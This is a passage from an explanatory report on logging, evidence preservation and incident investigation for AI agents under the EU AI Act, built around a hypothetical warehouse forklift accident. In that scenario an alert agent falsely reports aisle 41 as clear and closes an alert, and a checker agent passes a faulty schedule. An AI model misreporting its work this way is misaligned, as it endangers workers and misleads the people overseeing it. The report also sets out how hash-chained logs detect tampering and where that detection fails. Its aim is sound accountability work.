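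Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. All three articles start to apply in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Six months is much longer than the 30 days that model developers commonly keep prompts, but neither article requires a provider to obtain logs that another company controls.

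Technical standards may supply the missing detail. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard on logging, came out for comment in May. It covers how to choose which events to log and keep reassessing that choice, and also storage, retention, log protection and privacy. VDE, a German engineering association, says the draft distinguishes changes inside a system, such as sensor values, from changes outside it, such as new users or surroundings.

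The European draft refers to an international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, which StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes as including an information model for logged events. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) noted in June that neither was final. A provider that follows a harmonised European standard can be legally presumed to comply with the Act, so the European standard could matter more in practice than the short text of Article 12.

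The open-source project OpenTelemetry provides widely used formats for telemetry, the data a system automatically records about its own operation. But its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises tools not to record a model's instructions, inputs or outputs, or the arguments and results of tool calls, unless the developer opts in. It cites storage costs, regulation and the need to control who can see users' data.

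With these defaults, the warehouse's record of step 2 might show that the agent called a certain model at 02:10 and then used a tool named "close alert", along with how much text went in and out of the model. It would not include either aisle number. That record holds less than GPT-4o had in the outputs-only test, where it found 17% of the steps.

For live systems where sensitive data or volume is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the content in a separate store with its own access controls and linking to it from the telemetry. This suits accident investigation because engineers can monitor performance daily without reading anyone's messages. The field names may still change. According to TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure, the conventions had no official release as of 21 August 2026.

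### Aircraft and vehicle recorders

Airliners carry one recorder that keeps at least 25 hours of measurements, such as altitude, speed and control positions, and another that records cockpit sound. Official investigators, rather than the airline, normally read them. Most cars have a simpler event data recorder. Under US rules it has stored the last five seconds before a crash, and in 2024 NHTSA decided to extend this to twenty. If the airbags deploy, the recorder locks the data so nothing can overwrite it.

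A twenty-second recorder on the forklift would capture its speed and braking, but it would miss the supervisor's approval of the schedule forty seconds before the collision and the sensor failure a day earlier. A 25-hour recorder would just reach back to the sensor failure if somebody stopped it within about an hour of the collision.

People do not always stop a recorder in time. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines aircraft in flight. The cockpit voice recorder held only two hours of audio and kept running after the landing, so it overwrote the recording of the accident. European rules already required recorders on large new aircraft to hold 25 hours.

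Flight recorders are a less suitable model for what to log. Aircraft engineers can list the important measurements in advance, but an agent may act on any sentence in any document it reads, so the provider has to save the full text of those documents. An aircraft also carries its recorders with it, while the warehouse's evidence is spread across at least three companies. Keeping copies at more than one of them is safer. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, crash data that Tesla said it did not have was found in the car's own computer.

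### Storage, privacy, split records and tampering

Text is cheap to store. If the warehouse agents issue 360 schedules a day, with six model calls per schedule and 80 kilobytes of text per call, they produce about 170 megabytes a day, or 32 gigabytes over six months. Storing that costs less than a dollar a month at ordinary cloud prices. A single security camera can produce 32 gigabytes of video in two days. Cost is therefore a poor reason not to log an agent's inputs, unless the agent works with images or video.

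Privacy is a reason to limit how long complete logs are kept. Inputs may contain workers' names or medical details, and approval times reveal how fast each supervisor works. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period, and for longer where the agent does riskier work, such as making purchases or financial decisions. A company can put a redacted version in its report and keep the original for investigators.

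Redaction can destroy evidence. Chen and colleagues automatically removed file paths and possible personal identifiers from their traces, then inspected each trace by hand. An automatic filter that masked every number in the warehouse trace would hide the mismatch between aisles 14 and 41. If the filter replaced each number with a unique code, a reader could see that the numbers differed, but not that the digits were reversed.

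The warehouse's alert queue, the agents' trace and the model developer's logs should all carry the same identifier for each request, so that investigators can join records from different companies. Otherwise someone has to match them by time, which is slow and sometimes wrong. The contracts should also name a person at each company who can, at any hour, stop records from being deleted.

A company under suspicion might edit its own logs. It can make such edits detectable with hashes, short fingerprints computed from data. Changing one character of the data changes the hash. If each log entry includes the hash of the previous entry, anyone who alters an old entry has to recompute all the later ones. If the provider also sends the latest hash to the warehouse company every hour, it can't rewrite those entries unnoticed. The hash doesn't reveal the log's contents to the warehouse company.

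Hashes don't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software logged everything. They also can't reveal an edit someone made before sending the next hash.

### What to save first

Investigators of computer crime collect the evidence that will disappear soonest. In the warehouse, people's safety comes before that.

1. Make the area safe. Stop the forklifts, close the aisle and switch scheduling to manual. Pause the agents if possible, because restarting them may erase their working memory.
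2. Stop automatic deletion of camera footage and logs. Ask the provider and the model developer in writing to keep theirs.
3. Save whatever exists only while the systems are running, such as the agents' current sessions, the alert queue, the vehicles' positions and the approval screen. Photograph each system's clock next to a phone that sets its time from the network.
4. Copy the logs, settings and exact software versions, and compute a hash of each copy.
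5. Secure the faulty sensor and label it with the time and the name of whoever removed it.
6. Run tests on the copies. Before changing an original, tell the authority where the law requires it and write down what will change.

The first two steps need only a few phone calls and emails, and the shift manager can start them before anyone knows whether the agents contributed.

### Stopping the harm and the ban on alterations

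Suppose the same agents also run in 200 other warehouses. The provider wants to stop them from closing alerts tonight, before anyone else is hurt, but doing so changes the settings of a component involved in the accident. The European Commission lists such configuration changes among the alterations a provider may have to report under Article 73(6) before making them.

The article's wording, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is less restrictive than this suggests. It restricts only an "investigation which involves altering the AI system", and revoking a permission in order to protect people is not obviously an investigation. The provider also only has to *inform* the authorities, so it need not wait for a reply. The same paragraph requires corrective action, and Article 20 requires providers to correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system immediately if they have reason to think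 it breaks the Act's rules.

The Commission's draft guidance is stricter. It treats any change that could harm the authorities' assessment as an alteration they must be told about beforehand, even if the change is not part of an investigation. Article 73(6) has no explicit exception for emergencies, and the final guidance should add one.

Article 73(6) deals with what happens after a report, so a provider could also argue that the ban on unannounced changes does not apply before the first one. If that is right, a provider could install a fix at 03:00 without announcing it first, then file its report at noon. The evidence would be unprotected in the hours when it is easiest to lose.

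The rule probably doesn't bind any provider yet, and providers can usually avoid the conflict anyway. A provider can copy the current settings in a few minutes, send the authority two sentences describing the change, and then apply the change everywhere except on a frozen copy of the system from the accident. If someone could be hurt while the provider is making the copy, it should stop the agents first and record exactly what it did, because a second injury would be worse than losing some evidence.

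### A timed drill

A company can test whether its records are good enough by timing teams as they use them. An organiser plants a fault in a test copy of the agents, stages the accident and writes down the true cause. One team gets the records in their usual form and another gets the full set. Timing starts when the organiser phones in the accident and stops, for each question, when the team writes down an answer with a probability and the evidence for it.

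The teams should then swap kinds of record and work on a different fault, so that a difference in the teams' skill isn't mistaken for a difference between the records. Some drills should use faults in which the agents played no part, because otherwise a team could score well by always blaming the agents.

The table gives invented results for the warehouse accident, in hours after the phone call.

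| Question | Outputs only | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Did an AI agent take part? | 0.2 hours | 0.2 hours |
| Which component introduced the error? | 11 hours, 60% confident | 1.5 hours, 95% confident |
| Did another component fail to stop it? | No answer after 24 hours | 1.5 hours, 95% confident |
| Would an open alert have saved the worker? | 7 hours, 70% confident | 2 hours, 80% confident |
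| Why did the alert agent name aisle 41? | No answer after 24 hours | 6 hours, 83% confident |

The agents' two main errors look like good work to the team that has only outputs. At step 2, the alert agent reports that aisle 41 is clear and closes an alert. At step 5, the checker passes a schedule. The aisle number in the original alert and the message about the obstruction were both inputs, so this team doesn't have them. It discovers the mismatch only when the warehouse sends its alert queue and somebody matches the two records by time. The team with full records can compare the 14 in the alert with the 41 in the agent's report on one screen.

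Both teams would decide to report within the first day, since even 60% or 70% is far above the 9% threshold. The full records matter more for what the report can explain and what the provider should fix. If the provider had only the outputs, it might switch off the alert agent and leave 200 warehouses running a checker that ignores obstructions.

The organiser should mark the answers as well as the times, because a team can be quick by guessing. It also helps to time the wait for records separately from the reading. If the first team spent six of its eleven hours waiting for the alert queue, the company could save most of that time by arranging access in advance.
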